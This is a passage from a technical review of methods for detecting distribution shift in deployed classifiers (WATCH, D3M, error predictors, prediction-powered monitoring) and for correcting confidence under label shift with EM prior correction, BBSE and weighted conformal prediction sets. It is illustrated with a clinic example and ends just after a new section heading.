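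Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain the method as a series of bets against exchangeability. A gambler starts with one unit of money, and each new p-value p multiplies it by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where the gambler chooses ε from −1, 0 and 1 before seeing p. Choosing −1 is a bet on small p-values. A p-value of 0.1 then multiplies the money by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. While the data are exchangeable, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so no strategy makes money on average. If a shift pushes the p-values down to about 0.1, the money grows 111-fold in 14 cases.

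Under Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c if the data stay exchangeable. An operator who raises an alarm when the money reaches 100 times its starting value therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however long the monitor runs. Operators who accept occasional false alarms in return for faster detection can use a variant called the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which guarantees only that the first false alarm takes at least c cases on average.

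The nonconformity score determines whether a martingale needs labels. A score based on the distance from an input to its nearest neighbours needs no labels, but a martingale that uses it can detect only changes in the inputs. A score based on the model's error needs the true label for every new case.

### WATCH

An ordinary conformal martingale raises an alarm for any lasting departure from exchangeability that it can detect, even a harmless one. WATCH, the monitor that Prinster and colleagues propose, runs two martingales together. It is designed to adapt to a mild covariate shift and raise an alarm only if adaptation fails.

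WATCH's first martingale uses only the inputs. When it crosses a threshold, WATCH starts training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The classifier's outputs are used to estimate each input's importance weight, which is how much more likely the input is under the target than under the source. After the threshold is crossed, the second martingale, which uses the model's errors, weights the old scores by these estimates. It then tests a different hypothesis, that P(y | x) has not changed and the estimated weights are right. If it raises an alarm, at least one of these is false.

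If both martingales have grown, the cause is probably a covariate shift too severe for the weights to correct. If only the second has grown, concept shift is more likely, although the first may have failed to detect a change in the inputs.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on a survey of medical spending and made some kinds of respondent more common after the 500th case. The shift did no harm, because coverage of the unadjusted prediction intervals rose, but an ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed the intervals, kept coverage near its target and raised no alarm. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images slightly and left more than half unchanged, again only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. At the highest brightness, with 30% unchanged, both methods raised an alarm.

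WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to raise an alarm for concept shift on three data sets. A method that tracks how often prediction sets miss the true answer, with comparable control of false alarms, took 537, 603 and 803. Both methods received the true answer for every case, so these results do not apply to a team without labels. In consumer credit, where labels arrive at least a year late, WATCH could run its input martingale immediately but would have to wait for labels to run its other martingale.

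Prinster and colleagues have since corrected the theorem behind WATCH. It now allows a shift to depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. The covariate-shift hypothesis that WATCH tests satisfies this condition automatically.

### Disagreement between models

Models that fit the source data about equally well mostly give the same answers on familiar inputs. If they disagree on new inputs, the source data did not determine the answers there, and the deployed model may be wrong. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use this idea in a monitor called D3M, described in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*.

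1. Train a network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over the logits for each input, instead of a single set of logits. The deployed model predicts the class with the highest average probability.
2. Draw a batch of held-out source inputs, ignoring their labels. For each input, sample logits from the distribution, apply a temperature, and sample a class from the resulting probabilities. The sampled classes for the batch act as the predictions of an alternative model. Record the fraction that differ from the deployed model's predictions.
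3. Repeat the sampling many times and keep the largest fraction. This is the batch's maximum disagreement.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on many held-out batches to learn how large the maximum disagreement usually is.
5. In deployment, compute the maximum disagreement for each batch of new inputs in the same way. Raise an alarm if it is at or above the 90th percentile of the held-out values.

For example, if the 90th percentile is 14% and one set of sampled answers differs from the deployed model's on 11 of 50 new inputs (22%), D3M raises an alarm. Sampling takes little compute and needs no source data after deployment. However, the deployed model must have the special last layer, so a team has to plan for D3M before deployment.

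Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The first is between hospitals that supplied heart-disease records. The second is from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set whose creators collected images slightly differently. The third, in Camelyon17, is between hospitals that stain and scan slides of lymph-node tissue differently. The table gives detection rates for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs. Detectron is an earlier method that trains a new model to disagree with the deployed one on each batch.

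| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.38, 0.25, 0.69 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.74 | 0.89, 0.93, 0.99 |
| Detectron | 0.24, 0.57, 0.82 | 0.37, 0.54, 0.83 | 0.97, 1.00, 0.96 |
| Two-sample test on classifier outputs | 0.13, 0.22, 0.46 | 0.07, 0.05, 0.12 | 0.16, 0.38, 0.87 |
| Classifier separating source from target | 0.15, 0.51, 0.98 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.11, 0.59, 0.59 |

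Both disagreement methods do much better than the two-sample tests on CIFAR-10.1, where the inputs look almost the same as before. On heart disease, D3M's detection rate with 50 patients varies widely across ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33, and the classifier that separates source from target does better.

D3M's false-alarm rate on unshifted data was below 10% per batch in all these tests, so an operator who checks one batch a day could still see a false alarm about every ten days. The rate depends on the sampling temperature, and if the temperature is too high, D3M raises an alarm on every batch.

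Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records to test harmless shift. They trained a model on admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to admissions in later half-years. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, raised few alarms compared with other methods. They also trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients of other ages to the target data. Performance fell clearly and every method detected the shift, so D3M's advantage on these records was in avoiding unnecessary alarms.

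### What the D3M guarantee covers

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantee for an idealised version of D3M, with two classes and no concept shift. This version searches all models of a given type that are accurate on the source data for the one whose predictions differ most from the deployed model's. The real D3M replaces the search with sampling, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it.

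Part of the argument is sound. Suppose the correct labelling rule has not changed and is among the models searched. If the deployed model makes more errors on the target than on the source, it must disagree with the correct rule more often there. The correct rule is itself accurate on the source, so at least one source-accurate model disagrees with the deployed model more on the target than on the source.

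A disagreement monitor can raise an alarm when a shift is harmless. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a classifier that makes no mistakes, even after the inputs move to a new region. Another model matches it on the source data but gives different answers in the new region, so the monitor raises a false alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues state a condition under which a rise in disagreement would prove a rise in error, but no real shift can satisfy it. Disagreement must rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the error allowed on the source and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between source and target. This distance limits how much the probability of any event can change, including disagreement between two models, so disagreement can rise by at most κ, which is less than 2(κ + ε). The guarantee therefore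 only lets us detect greater disagreement, which a harmless shift can also cause.

The idealised version can also miss real harm. It compares the largest disagreement on the source with the largest on the target, and a poorly trained model may already disagree widely with accurate alternatives on the source. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the largest disagreement does not rise from source to target, the detection rate is no better than roughly the false-alarm rate. They recommend training a more accurate model, because this lowers the largest possible disagreement on the source.

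### Tracking predicted errors

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict when the first will make large errors. The second model only has to rank cases well enough to pick out many of these errors, which it can do without being very accurate.

Amoukou and colleagues train this error predictor on labelled source data, then use further labelled data to choose two thresholds. One defines a large error, and the other is the predicted error above which the monitor flags a case. They search for the pair that flags the highest share of large errors while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.

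Suppose that 10% of source cases have large errors and the monitor flags 8% of all source cases, 6.4% correctly and 1.6% falsely. In deployment, it flags 20%. If false flags are still at most 1.6% of all cases, at least 18.4% of cases must now have large errors, up from 10%. The monitor subtracts a margin for sampling error from this figure so that, with high probability, the bound holds at every point in time. The operator can therefore check it after every case, and the overall chance of a false alarm stays low.

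The alarm has two versions. The strict version compares the 18.4% with the 10% of source cases that had large errors, and the sensitive version compares it with the 6.4% that the monitor correctly flagged. Ignoring the margins, the strict version raises an alarm when the monitor flags more than 11.6% of cases, and the sensitive version when it flags more than 8%. The monitor flagged 8% of source cases, so the sensitive version tests whether inputs of the kind that used to cause large errors have become more common.

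Control of false alarms depends on false flags not becoming more common. Amoukou and colleagues checked this assumption using the true labels and found that it held in about half of their shifts. When it failed, the increase was often less than one percentage point, which would rarely matter. A team without target labels cannot check the assumption on its own data.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the sensitive version on about 7,300 simulated shifts in data on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. They removed most examples of a subgroup from the training data, then brought that subgroup back in deployment. The monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error predictors explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors, which supports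 the claim that a rough ranking is enough. However, the simulations favour this kind of monitor because the harm comes from identifiable subgroups on which the model is weak.

Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from individual US states and applied them to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average 427 cases after they began. Only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The researchers counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been trivial.

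They also compared their monitor with Detectron on the health data. With 3,000 cases, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their monitor detected 63%, and 2% of its alarms were false. The comparison did not include D3M.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) apply similar monitoring to test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model keeps adjusting itself to unlabelled inputs. Because these adjustments can make the model worse, monitoring is more important here. Their monitor uses a model's outputs in place of the missing labels, and raises an alarm when a lower bound on the running average error exceeds the source error by more than a set tolerance. According to Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, the control of false alarms depends on assumptions about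 the error rates of the model that supplies these substitute labels. When Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested the monitor on CIFAR-10 images with gradually increasing noise, the true error passed the limit at step 600, but the monitor raised no alarm before the run ended.

### A fall in precision without a reliable alarm

None of the label-free monitors above can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) shows how much damage such a shift can do in a plausible case.

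Lafrance and colleagues used a survey of mental health among technology workers. A classifier predicts whether a person has sought treatment, relying heavily on whether they report that their mental health interferes with work. The researchers fitted a causal model to the survey and used it to generate artificial respondents. They then weakened the link between interference and treatment in 20 steps, up to 50%. This could happen in practice if people came to see professional help as inaccessible and tried to manage alone. The survey answers that the classifier uses kept the same distribution throughout.

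Precision, the share of people predicted to have sought treatment who had done so, was 0.78 at the start. It fell below 0.70 when the link was about 35% weaker, and was 0.69 at the end. Over the same period, accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. In 50 repetitions of the simulation, the amount of weakening at which precision fell below 0.70 varied widely, with a 95% interval from 21% to 44%.

Lafrance and colleagues ran three kinds of monitor on the inputs. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the classifier's three most important features showed no significant change, and a monitor for unusual combinations of features never raised an alarm. The third monitor, which measured how far each feature's distribution had moved, exceeded its threshold several times. One of these alarms came when the link was only 5% weaker and precision was still 0.78. The alarms did not become more common as the damage grew, so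 an operator could not have used them to detect it.

Lafrance and colleagues did not test D3M or the error predictor, but the same limit applies to both. The simulation excludes any change in the inputs by design, so it does not show how often harmful shifts leave the inputs unchanged.

### Adding a few labels

Zhang and colleagues propose prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines a few true labels with many unlabelled inputs. A second model labels all the inputs, and the true labels show how far its labels mislead. The estimated error of the deployed model is

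error on unlabelled inputs, judged by the second model + (true error on labelled inputs − error on labelled inputs, judged by the second model).

Suppose the second model estimates the deployed model's error rate at 12% on the unlabelled inputs and 13% on the labelled inputs, where the true rate is 20%. The corrected estimate for the unlabelled inputs is then 12% + (20% − 13%) = 19%. The bracketed term corrects the second model's bias, so the corrected estimate is right on average however bad the second model is. A better second model makes it less noisy. The monitor also learns from past data how much to rely on the second model.

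Like the label-free monitors, this monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the running average error exceeds an upper bound on the source error by more than a tolerance. But it controls false alarms without any assumption about the kind of shift, and it can detect concept shift. The labelled cases must be a random sample of current ones. If only the difficult cases are labelled, or the labels arrive a year late, the estimate does not describe the model's current error.

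In the noisy-image test, each step supplied one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The monitor that used both raised an alarm at about step 760, 160 steps after the true error passed the limit. A monitor that used only the labelled images took about 200 steps after the limit. In a second test, a small language model received questions that became too hard for it. The combined monitor raised an alarm about 220 steps after the limit, and the labels-only monitor after about 250. A stronger second model shortened the delay further. The unlabelled data thus reduced the delay by 12% to 20%, but most of the benefit came from having some true labels.

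Both monitors are slow partly because they track the average error since deployment began, and earlier good performance keeps that average low. The combined monitor is therefore better suited to detecting lasting deterioration than a sudden failure that needs a response within a few cases.

### What an operator can conclude

Even a genuine alarm has a different meaning for each monitor:

| Monitor | What a genuine alarm means | Target labels needed |
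|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test or input martingale | The inputs have changed | None |
| D3M | Models that fit the source data disagree more on the new inputs | None |
| Error predictor | Inputs of a kind that used to cause large errors are more common | None |
| WATCH, error martingale | P(y given x) has changed, or the estimated importance weights are wrong | Every case |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | The average error has exceeded the limit | A random sample at each step |

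The chance that an alarm is genuine also depends on how common harmful shifts are. Suppose 5% of batches come after a harmful shift and D3M performs as it did on 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, with a 74% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. An alarm then raises the probability of a harmful shift from 5% to 28%. This justifies labelling some cases, but probably not withdrawing the model.

If there is no alarm, the probability falls from 5% to 1.5%. With the 25% detection rate for 20 heart patients, it falls only to 4.2%. For a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, so the probability stays at 5% with or without an alarm. An operator can therefore take the absence of an alarm as evidence against shifts that the monitor usually detects in batches of that size, but not as evidence that the model's confidence is still right. To check the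 confidence, the operator needs to label a few random cases regularly, even without alarms.

After an alarm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that most clearly belong to the target and checking the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this took a hundred to a thousand times fewer labels than the whole sample would have needed. The method finds serious harm quickly, but these inputs are the least like the source, so the model's accuracy may be lower on them than on the target as a whole.

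The operator also cannot tell from an alarm how to correct the confidence. At the clinic, any good input monitor would have detected the rise in positive results, but the right correction depended on which kind of shift had caused the rise.

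## How does EM prior correction adjust confidence when class frequencies change?

Suppose the clinic learns that the disease is spreading in the new town, but ill and healthy people respond to the test as before. This is called label shift. It is most plausible when the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives medical diagnosis and object recognition as typical cases. The clinic then needs to estimate the new prevalence, which is the harder part, and use it to compute new confidences.

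### The Bayes correction

Write p_s for probabilities in the source and p_t for probabilities in the target. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a member of class y produces input x in the source is

p_s(x | y) = p_s(y | x) × p_s(x) ÷ p_s(y).

The same equation holds in the target with p_t throughout. Under label shift the two left-hand sides are equal, so the right-hand sides are too. Rearranging them gives

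p_t(y | x) = [p_s(x) ÷ p_t(x)] × [p_t(y) ÷ p_s(y)] × p_s(y | x).

The first bracket is the same for every class, so it cancels when we scale the probabilities to add up to 1. The second bracket is the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one, which we call the class weight, w(y). To correct the probabilities, we therefore multiply each one by its class weight and divide by the sum of these products.

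If the prevalence has risen from 10% to 40%, the class weight is 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4 for ill patients and 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 0.67 for healthy ones. For a patient who tests positive, the weighted values are 0.471 × 4 = 1.88 for ill and 0.529 × 0.67 = 0.35 for healthy, so the chance of illness is 1.88 ÷ 2.23, or 84%. For a patient who tests negative, the chance of illness rises from 2.4% to 12.9%.

With two classes, the Bayes correction multiplies every patient's odds of illness by the same number, here 6. This can change the model's answer, as when it raises a patient's chance of illness from 47% to 84%. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it moves both probabilities towards 50% or away from it, but never across. The Bayes correction can also change which cases the model is most confident about. Suppose a richer test gives one patient a 5% chance of illness and another a 90% chance. At first the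 model is more confident about the first patient (95% healthy). After the correction, it is 76% confident that the first patient is healthy and 98% confident that the second is ill. A model that abstains on its least confident cases would therefore refer different patients to a doctor.

### Estimating the new frequencies

The clinic does not know the new prevalence. It could estimate it by averaging the old probabilities over the new patients, which gives 0.38 × 47.1% + 0.62 × 2.4% = 19.4%. This is too low because the old probabilities are based on a prevalence of 10%, but it is closer to the truth than 10% was. Correcting the probabilities with this estimate and averaging again should give a better one.

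*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) showed that repeating this is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when some data are missing. Here the missing data are the target labels.

1. Take the source class frequencies as the first estimate, π₀.
2. E-step: apply the Bayes correction to every target case, using the current estimate πᵣ. For case k, the corrected probability of class y is pᵣ(y | xₖ) = wᵣ(y) p_s(y | xₖ) ÷ Σⱼ wᵣ(j) p_s(j | xₖ), where wᵣ(y) = πᵣ(y) ÷ p_s(y).
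3. M-step: average the corrected probabilities over all N target cases to get the next estimate, πᵣ₊₁(y) = (1 ÷ N) Σₖ pᵣ(y | xₖ).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

At the clinic, the algorithm runs as follows.

| Round | Prevalence used | Chance of illness after a positive | Chance of illness after a negative | New prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 47.1% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
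| 2 | 19.4% | 65.8% | 5.1% | 28.1% |
| 3 | 28.1% | 75.8% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 33.8% | 80.3% | 10.2% | 36.8% |
| 5 | 36.8% | 82.3% | 11.5% | 38.4% |
| Limit | 40.0% | 84.2% | 12.9% | 40.0% |

Each later round roughly halves the remaining gap. The algorithm leaves the model unchanged and uses only its outputs, so it works the same way for a chest X-ray with a million pixels.

Saerens and colleagues tested EM prior correction on three medical data sets. They trained small neural networks on 50 cases of each class, then applied them to new data in which one class made up only 20% of cases. On diabetes records, EM estimated that class's frequency at 24.8%, and the correction raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%. With the true frequencies, accuracy would have been 78.3%. The correction raised accuracy from 68.0% to 75.7% on liver disorders, but only from 91.3% to 92.0% on breast cancer, probably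 because the breast cancer measurements already separate the two classes well, so adjusting the class frequencies changes few predictions. The researchers measured accuracy and did not report calibration.

### Why the likelihood has no false peaks

EM looks for the class frequencies that make the observed target inputs most probable. Under label shift, the probability of an input xₖ is the sum over classes of p_s(xₖ | y) π(y). Bayes' rule lets us replace p_s(xₖ | y) by p_s(y | xₖ) ÷ p_s(y), times a factor that does not depend on π. The logarithm of the probability of the whole sample, the log-likelihood, is then

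ℓ(π) = constant + Σₖ log Σᵧ [p_s(y | xₖ) ÷ p_s(y)] π(y).

Each term is the logarithm of a linear function of π, so it is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards. The sum of these terms is also concave, so it cannot have a lower peak beside its highest one. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that EM cannot stop at a merely local peak, which Saerens and colleagues had warned might happen. They also proved that the likelihood has an upper limit if every class occurs in the source. EM therefore reaches the same likelihood from any starting estimate that gives every class some probability. A class that starts at zero stays there, because the E-step multiplies by its current frequency.

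For the clinic, the log-likelihood per patient is 0.38 log(0.1 + 0.7π) + 0.62 log(0.9 − 0.7π), which peaks where 0.1 + 0.7π equals the observed 0.38. If the sensitivity equals the false-positive rate, the log-likelihood is flat in π, so EM stays at its starting value. The Rogan-Gladen estimator also fails in this case.

Concavity also doesn't guarantee that the maximum of the likelihood is the true class frequency. If positives rose because the test got worse, EM still converges to a prevalence of 40%. Its corrected confidence in a positive result is then 84%, which is further from the true 21% than the uncorrected 47%.

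The likelihood can also be used to test whether to correct at all. Saerens and colleagues take twice the difference between the log-likelihoods at EM's estimate and at the old frequencies. If the frequencies have not changed and the sample is large, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are classes. For 1,000 patients at the clinic it is about 250, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In their simulations, correcting when nothing had changed lowered accuracy slightly, from 87.0% to 86.9%, and the statistic was never significant in those runs. This check assumes label shift, as EM does, so a significant result could also occur because the clinic's diagnostic test has become worse.

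Alexandari and colleagues recommend setting the old frequencies in the class weights to the model's average output on held-out source cases, rather than counting the source labels. With no shift and plenty of data, EM returns the old frequencies only if they equal the model's average output on source data. For a calibrated model, this average matches the label frequencies, as it does at the clinic.

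### Black box shift estimation

The main alternative, which Lipton and colleagues call black box shift estimation (BBSE), estimates class weights from the model's predicted classes rather than its probabilities.

1. Run the model on held-out source data. For every pair of predicted class and true class, record the share of all cases that have that pair. These shares form the confusion matrix, C.
2. Run the model on the target inputs and record the share of cases it assigns to each class, q.
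3. Solve the linear equations C w = q for the class weights w.

The equations hold because label shift leaves each class's inputs unchanged, so a fixed model makes the same mix of predictions for members of that class as before. At the clinic, 8% of the original patients were ill and tested positive, 9% were healthy and tested positive, 2% were ill and tested negative, and 81% were healthy and tested negative. The equations are

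0.08 w(ill) + 0.09 w(healthy) = 0.38
0.02 w(ill) + 0.81 w(healthy) = 0.62.

Subtracting the second from nine times the first gives 0.70 w(ill) = 2.80, so w(ill) = 4 and w(healthy) = 0.67. The prevalence is again 4 × 10% = 40%. With two classes, this is the Rogan-Gladen estimator written differently. Saerens and colleagues described the method as standard in 2002, and Lipton and colleagues trace it to epidemiology in 1966. The 2018 paper added error bounds and applied the method to images.

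BBSE and EM agree exactly here because the test has only two results. A neural network usually gives each input a different probability. EM uses those differences, while basic BBSE uses only the predicted class.

EM therefore needs calibrated probabilities, while BBSE works with a biased or uncalibrated model but needs labelled source data for the confusion matrix. That matrix must be invertible so that only one set of weights solves the equations. A rare class can easily make it non-invertible. Suppose the clinic predicted whichever class was more probable. Even a patient who tests positive has only a 47% chance of illness at the old prevalence, so the model would predict that everybody is healthy. The matrix would then have a row of zeros and could not be inverted. A "soft" version of BBSE avoids this problem by using average probabilities in place of predicted classes. The average predicted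 probability of illness was 38.1% for ill source patients and 6.9% for healthy ones, and it is 19.4% for the new patients. The new prevalence is therefore (19.4 − 6.9) ÷ (38.1 − 6.9), or 40%.

BBSE can also estimate a negative prevalence, whereas EM's estimates always lie between 0 and 1. If only 5% of new patients tested positive, for example, BBSE would estimate a prevalence of −7%. Users normally replace negative weights with zero. Regularised Learning under Label Shifts (RLLS), a 2019 successor to BBSE, adds a penalty that stabilises the weights when the target sample is small. Chow (2022), in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, places EM and the confusion-matrix methods in one large family and derives an estimator with the smallest variance in that family for large samples.

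### How estimation errors affect the corrected confidence

The clinic's 38% share of positive tests comes from a sample of patients, so it is uncertain. With 100 patients, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is about 7 percentage points, even if the clinic knows the test's sensitivity and false-positive rate exactly. An estimate one standard error too low or too high would put the chance of illness after a positive test at 80% or 88% instead of 84%. With 1,000 patients, the standard error is about 2 points. A less accurate test would make it larger, because the error in the share of positives is divided by the difference between the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Reducing that difference from 0.7 to 0.1 makes the resulting error in prevalence seven times as large. Lipton and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the error bound for BBSE grows as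 the confusion matrix gets closer to being non-invertible.

Errors in the original confidences also carry over. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, group predictions into bins, measure how often each class occurs in each bin of source data, and apply the Bayes correction to those frequencies. They prove that, in any bin, the total error over the classes is at most

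2κ × (error on the source) + 2 × (largest error in a class weight) ÷ (smallest non-zero class weight),

where κ is the largest class weight divided by the smallest non-zero one. At the clinic κ is 6, so the bound allows source errors to grow twelvefold. The actual growth is smaller but still substantial. If the model gave patients with negative results a 3.4% chance of illness instead of 2.4%, their corrected chance would be 17.4% instead of 12.9%.

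### Measuring calibration error without target labels

With estimated class weights, a team can also find out how badly calibrated the original model has become. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, estimate how often class c occurs among target cases in a given bin as

w(c) × (share of source cases that belong to c and fall in the bin) ÷ (share of target cases that fall in the bin).

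For the clinic's positive results, this is 4 × 0.08 ÷ 0.38 = 84%. The old model gives 47%, a gap of 37 points. For negative results, the gap is 10.5 points. The average gap, weighted by the shares of positive and negative results, is about 21 points. The clinic can calculate this without examining any new patients.

Popordanoska and colleagues tested the estimate of calibration error on Amazon reviews, where models predict star ratings, and on wildlife photographs from camera traps. They created label shift by resampling, so the label-shift assumption held by design. Errors are given as average squared gaps per class, multiplied by 100. For RoBERTa, a language model, the error rose from 0.92 on source reviews to 2.27 on target reviews, and the label-free estimate for the target was 2.02. For a large vision transformer, the error on the photographs rose from 0.75 to 1.08, and the estimate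 was 1.38. Across eight models, the estimates ranged from 15% too low to 28% too high. They are accurate enough to show that calibration has worsened, but not to rank models with similar errors.

Their later paper, *LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024), uses slides of lymph-node tissue to examine how much data the estimate needs. With 1,000 source and 1,000 target examples, the estimate was too high on average. It improved with larger samples, and the paper suggests about 4,000. The estimate also became more variable as the shift grew.

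LaSCal then recalibrates the model by choosing the temperature that minimises the estimated calibration error on the target, whereas ordinary temperature scaling uses labelled source data. The table gives the error on each data set, averaged over four models. The error is again calculated from squared gaps, but is now summed over the classes. EM-BCTS is a label-shift method that combines EM with a recalibration step on source data. In the two CIFAR sources, the most common class has ten times as many images as the rarest, while all four targets have equal numbers of every class.

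| Data | Classes | Uncorrected | Source temperature | EM-BCTS | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.62 | 4.88 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.47 | 28.54 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon reviews | 5 | 19.19 | 6.10 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| Camera-trap photographs | 20 | 19.36 | 17.33 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

LaSCal always outperforms the source temperature, but EM-BCTS does slightly better than LaSCal on CIFAR-10 and on the reviews. LaSCal's large gain on CIFAR-100 may come partly from uninformative probabilities. Popordanoska and colleagues noticed that LaSCal's temperature there was much higher than those of related methods, and they suspect the optimisation process is the cause. A very high temperature gives every class nearly the same probability, and on a target with 100 equally common classes, such probabilities have almost no class-wise calibration error.

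On the reviews, the ordinary ECE of the predicted class is a check that is harder to pass in this way. For one model, it fell from 19.05% to 3.47% with the source temperature and to 2.78% with LaSCal, a real but small improvement over the source temperature.

LaSCal only sets a temperature, so at the clinic it could measure the 37-point gap for positive results but not close it. The Bayes correction uses the same class weights and removes the gap completely.

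### Prediction sets under label shift

Conformal prediction sets can miss the true class far more often than intended when a rare class becomes common. Suppose the clinic calibrates on 100 of its original patients, 10 ill and 90 healthy, and tolerates a miss rate of 15%. The nonconformity score is one minus the old model's probability for the patient's true class. Healthy patients score 0.02 if they test negative and 0.47 if they test positive, while ill patients score 0.53 if they test positive and 0.98 if they test negative. The threshold is 0.47, so every patient's set contains only "healthy". This covers 90% of the original patients but only 60% of those in the new town.

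Podkopaev and Ramdas fix this by weighting each calibration example by its class weight, so the 10 ill patients count as 40 and the 90 healthy ones as 60. For each candidate class, the method also adds that class's weight at the highest possible score to represent the new patient. The threshold is the lowest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 85% of the total weight. It rises to 0.53 for both candidate classes. Patients who test positive now get a set with both classes, those who test negative still get "healthy" alone, and coverage in the new town is 92%.

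If the class weights are exactly right, the coverage guarantee holds for any sample size. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the same theorem, which requires every target class to occur in the source. With estimated weights, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove only that coverage approaches its target as the samples used for estimation grow without limit. Their proof also assumes that the running total never exactly equals the required level at any score. Near such a point, a small error in the weights can move the threshold to a different score. At the clinic, any prevalence estimate above 14% gives 92% coverage, but an estimate of 13% gives the old sets, with 60% coverage.

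In a test on wine quality, the rarest of three classes grew from 10% to 40% of cases. Prediction sets with the true weights were close to their target coverage, those with BBSE weights fell slightly short, and uncorrected sets did much worse. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) extends the approach to numerical labels and reports that weights from BBSE, RLLS or maximum likelihood all restore coverage.

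A team can avoid estimating weights by setting a separate threshold for each class. Label shift does not change the distribution of scores within a class, so each class keeps its coverage whatever the new frequencies are. *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) gives an example with pictures of birds, cats and dogs, in which dogs made up 60% of the calibration set but none of the test set. Separate thresholds kept the target coverage, while a pooled threshold could miss it by a wide margin.

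Using a separate threshold for each class makes the sets larger and leaves fewer calibration examples per threshold. With only 10 ill patients to calibrate on, the clinic would have to include "ill" in every patient's set, and the average set would contain 1.62 classes, compared with 1.38 for the weighted method. Separate thresholds are therefore most attractive when there are few classes and plenty of labelled source data for each.

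*PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) keeps the class weights but accounts for the error in them. It requires a stronger guarantee, known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC). With probability at least 1 − δ over the samples drawn, the threshold must have a miss rate of at most ε on the target.

The method starts with a confidence interval for every entry of the confusion matrix and for the share of target cases in each predicted class. It then solves the BBSE equations by Gaussian elimination, which subtracts multiples of one equation from another, and tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each number at every step. This gives an interval for each class weight, and the method picks a threshold that is safe for all the weights in those intervals. For example, if 38% of 1,000 new patients test positive, a 95% interval for that share is about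 35% to 41%. The class weight for illness then lies between 3.6 and 4.4, even before allowing for errors in the confusion matrix. With 10 classes, the method starts with 110 intervals, and each must be wide enough for all of them to hold at once.

Si and colleagues tested the method on five data sets with δ = 0.0005, strict enough that all 100 repetitions of an experiment should meet the limit with 95% probability. Their method always passed. In a heart-disease survey whose rarer class grew from 6% to 36%, treating the BBSE weights as exact failed the test, even with 42,000 labelled source cases and as many unlabelled target cases. A method can fail this test and still have the right coverage on average, so the failure doesn't mean the BBSE weights were poor estimates.

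The drawback of the extra safety is greatest when the shift is small. When one CIFAR-10 class grew from 10% to 40% of images, the sets were much smaller than those of the only other method that met the guarantee. When the class grew only to 18%, that advantage disappeared. The method returns no sets if there are too few data for the intervals to rule out division by zero during the elimination. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) derives narrower confidence regions for the class weights and uses them to give conformal sets a finite-sample guarantee when the weights are unknown.

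These intervals allow for sampling error but still assume label shift. If the clinic's test has become worse while the prevalence has stayed at 10%, the true class weight for illness is 1, far outside the interval from 3.6 to 4.4.

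## When does EM prior correction make confidence worse?

EM prior correction can make a slightly wrong confidence much worse. It assumes label shift, calibrated source probabilities, enough target cases to estimate the new class frequencies, and a complete list of classes. Each assumption can fail on its own, and only some of the failures are detectable from unlabelled data.

### When a class produces different inputs

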